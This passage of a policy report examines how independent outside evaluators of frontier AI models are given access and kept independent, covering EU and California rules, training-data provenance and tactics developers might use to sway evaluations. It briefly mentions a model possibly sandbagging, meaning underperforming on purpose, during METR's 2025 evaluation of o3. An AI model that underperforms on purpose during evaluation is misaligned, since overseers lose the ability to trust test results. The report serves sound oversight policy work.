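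Logs cover only the tests that the evaluator could run. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three levels.

| Level | What the evaluator can do | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send requests and read the answers, with minimal information about the model | A minor update, or a model with low risk |
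| AL2 | Also see some internal quantities, such as the probabilities of possible words, with substantial information | A significant jump in ability |
| AL3 | Examine the model's internals fully and fine-tune it, with comprehensive information | A step change in ability, or a release decision that depends on the result |

The levels matter because a dangerous ability can be present without showing up in ordinary answers. If a model refuses to explain how to make a toxin, an evaluator with AL1 access might not be able to tell whether it lacks the ability or was trained to refuse. An evaluator who can fine-tune the model could try to remove the refusals and ask again. (Some developers provide a version without refusals even to evaluators who see only its answers.) METR had a similar difficulty with OpenAI's o3 in 2025, when it warned that its test was "not robust to sandbagging by the model",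 as Uuk notes.

Evaluators also have limited time. According to Charnock and colleagues, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Deeper access could let an evaluator work out trade secrets from a model's internal quantities or learn how to get around its safeguards. An evaluator who works for several developers might also unintentionally carry ideas from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks with controlled interfaces, confidentiality agreements and supervised rooms, which other industries already use.

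Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve rather than how deeply the auditor can look. Auditors at the lower levels rely heavily on what a company tells them, while auditors at the highest could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level, which matches the best current practice, as a baseline for frontier AI. They want the most advanced developers to reach the second soon, and say that the top two aren't yet feasible.

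Several of the paper's authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have an interest in its proposals similar to that of the evaluators who signed the September open letter. The paper's proposed limits on auditors include waiting periods for people moving in either direction between developers and auditors, standard terms to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and a body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

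Rules have to cover access and publication separately, as the terms of the 2026 embedded evaluations show. An evaluator with complete access and no right to publish can help a developer fix its model but can't tell the public much. One with AL1 access and full control of its report may be more useful to a buyer.

### What laws and official guidance now require

In July, the European Commission (2025) published the safety chapter of a voluntary Code of Practice, which developers can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories promise to have independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models. An independent evaluator must have no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer and must reach its conclusions free from the developer's control. The Code doesn't specify how large a fee creates dependence. An evaluator that gets 2% of its income from the developer would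 presumably pass and one that gets 80% would fail, but it is unclear where between them the limit lies.

Signatories also promise adequate access and time. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Signatories may not store or analyse the evaluator's test inputs and outputs without permission. This protection is valuable because a developer could otherwise collect the questions while an outsider was testing its model.

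A developer can skip the outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when the new model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one it has already assessed. The second is when an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days, finds no qualified evaluator. In the second case, the developer must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The European Commission lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI has signed only the safety chapter, and Meta isn't on the list.

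Under the Code, the developer still appoints the evaluator. The AI Act lets the European Commission appoint one instead when it needs to check a developer's compliance or investigate a serious risk. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how these evaluations work. It took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can demand access to a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, up to everything the developer's own employees can see. It can also make the developer switch off logs that would show what the Commission is testing.

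When it appoints an outside expert, the Commission must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, as well as contracts with any developer over at least the past 12 months, but it doesn't have to reject an expert with such ties. Experts must declare their interests, which Uuk had found the draft didn't require. The Commission can dismiss an expert if serious doubts arise about their independence. The regulation's article on experts doesn't include the waiting period Uuk wanted for later jobs.

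Developers can object to an expert, which might help them keep out critics. But an objection is grounds for dismissing the expert only if it "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert doesn't meet the legal criteria.

This is the strongest of the current rules, because the developer controls neither the choice of evaluator nor the evaluator's access to the model. It is also very new, and the Commission will probably use it in a few important cases rather than for every model.

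California's governor signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from 2029 anyone who audits an AI system's compliance with state law must join a public register. Auditors may not audit their own work. They may accept a reasonable fee, but may not have other interests that would be expected to impair their independence. They can't assign anyone to an audit who, as an employee of the company, had a material role in the audited matter in the past 12 months. Nobody working on an audit can seek, negotiate or accept a job with the audited company.

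The job talks between Anthropic and a person working on METR's November assessment would break this last rule if they happened during a covered audit. But the rule would allow the talks to start the day after the audit ended. Earlier versions of the bill would have banned such jobs for 12 months after the audit, but lawmakers removed that ban. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's standards instead of these rules.

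The other law creates a scheme for "independent verification organizations". Developers don't have to hire one. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) allows these organizations to accept market-rate payment from the company they assess, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. Each year, they must report changes in their funding. A state agency has until 2028 to write the detailed criteria, and the software industry group BSA complains that the law sets few objective minimum qualifications. California's main frontier AI law, from 2025, doesn't require outside audits either. Lawmakers dropped that requirement from earlier proposals, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*.

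A ban on tying an evaluator's pay to the results removes the most direct pressure. The evaluator may still hope to be hired again, and the Gujarat trial suggests that this hope can be enough to corrupt an audit.

| Rule | Who chooses the evaluator | Money | Past jobs | Future jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | The developer | No financial dependence | No fixed period | No fixed period |
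| EU implementing regulation | The Commission | Contracts with developers over at least 12 months count against an expert | Shared staff count against an expert | No waiting period |
| California AB 1405 | No restriction | Reasonable fee allowed | 12-month limit for work on the audited matter | No talks during the audit |
| California SB 813 | The company, if it wants one | Market fee allowed, but not payment by results | Criteria due by 2028 | Criteria due by 2028 |
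| International network's guidance | No rule | No rule | No rule | No rule |

The last row shows a gap in the network's guidance. The guidance is written for outside evaluators but covers only how to run automated tests, so an evaluator could follow every recommendation and still own shares in the developer.

### Records and labels for training data

An independent evaluator cannot tell where a model's opinions came from if nobody recorded the sources of its training text. A provenance record lists where each document came from, when the developer collected it, and how the developer processed it.

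The AI Act requires developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU to publish a summary of their training content. Under the Commission's template, most of them should name the top 10% of the web domains they collected, by amount of text. The list would show that a developer had used Reddit, but not that a peptide seller had written some of the posts. The placed comments that Graf and colleagues studied would also appear under the hosting site's name.

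Records can also be incomplete. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, audited more than 1,800 text datasets and found that popular hosting sites left out licence information for over 70% of them. Records of payment would probably be much less complete, because dataset builders usually know which licence they chose but rarely know who paid for a blog post.

Signatories of the EU Code agree to check their training data for signs of tampering. The measure is in the section on insider threats and is meant to prevent sabotage, so a developer could reasonably read it as covering hidden triggers but not a brand's promotional articles.

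Rules on paid content work at an earlier stage. Since October 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission has banned fake consumer reviews, including those from people who don't exist or never used the product, and it can seek fines for knowing violations. The ban probably covers many posts by sellers who pose as customers. But enforcement depends on finding out who wrote the posts, and a seller in another country may face little risk of a fine.

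Publishers could easily attach a standard machine-readable label to every passage of openly paid text, such as Time's ads. Developers could then exclude the text or keep the label when quoting it.

Labels can favour dishonest advertisers if developers simply delete all labelled text. Suppose a corpus contains 100 labelled advertisements for one brand and 50 covert posts promoting its rival. Deleting the labelled text leaves only the covert posts. Developers therefore need to combine labels with searches for repeated wording and suspicious accounts. Provenance records make those searches easier and let developers find and remove a campaign's text if someone later exposes it.

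### Which rule works against which tactic

The table assumes that people obey each rule and that someone checks. "Stops" means the rule removes the opportunity, "reveals" means a checker can see what happened, and "misses" means the tactic can continue unnoticed. Recusal includes bans on job negotiations. Rules on separate funding and on publication rights apply only to outside evaluations, so a developer could still use most of these tactics in its own tests.

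| Tactic | Registration | Recusal | Separate funding | Publication rights and data access | Provenance records and labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund questions that lead away from the product | Misses | Misses | Stops, if the fund sets the agenda | Misses | Misses |
| Fund people whose methods already suit the company | Misses | Misses | Stops, if the fund ignores records built with company money | Misses | Misses |
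| Choose a flattering measure at the start | Misses | Misses | Stops | Reveals | Misses |
| Switch to a flattering measure afterwards | Reveals | Misses | Stops | Reveals | Misses |
| Give rival models worse settings | Reveals | Misses | Stops | Reveals | Misses |
| Publish only the best results | Reveals | Misses | Stops | Stops | Misses |
| Pay for a favourable review of the evidence | Misses | Stops | Stops | Reveals | Misses |
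| Write the evaluator's report | Misses | Misses | Stops | Stops, if the evaluator has editorial control | Misses |
| Demand proof that no test could supply | Reveals, if the plan says what would count as proof | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| Offer the evaluator a job | Misses | Stops during the evaluation; later only with a waiting period | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| End access after a critical report | Misses | Misses | Misses | Stops, if a law guarantees access | Misses |
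| Place labelled advertising in web text | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses | Reveals |
| Place covert advertising in web text | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses, unless a search finds the campaign |
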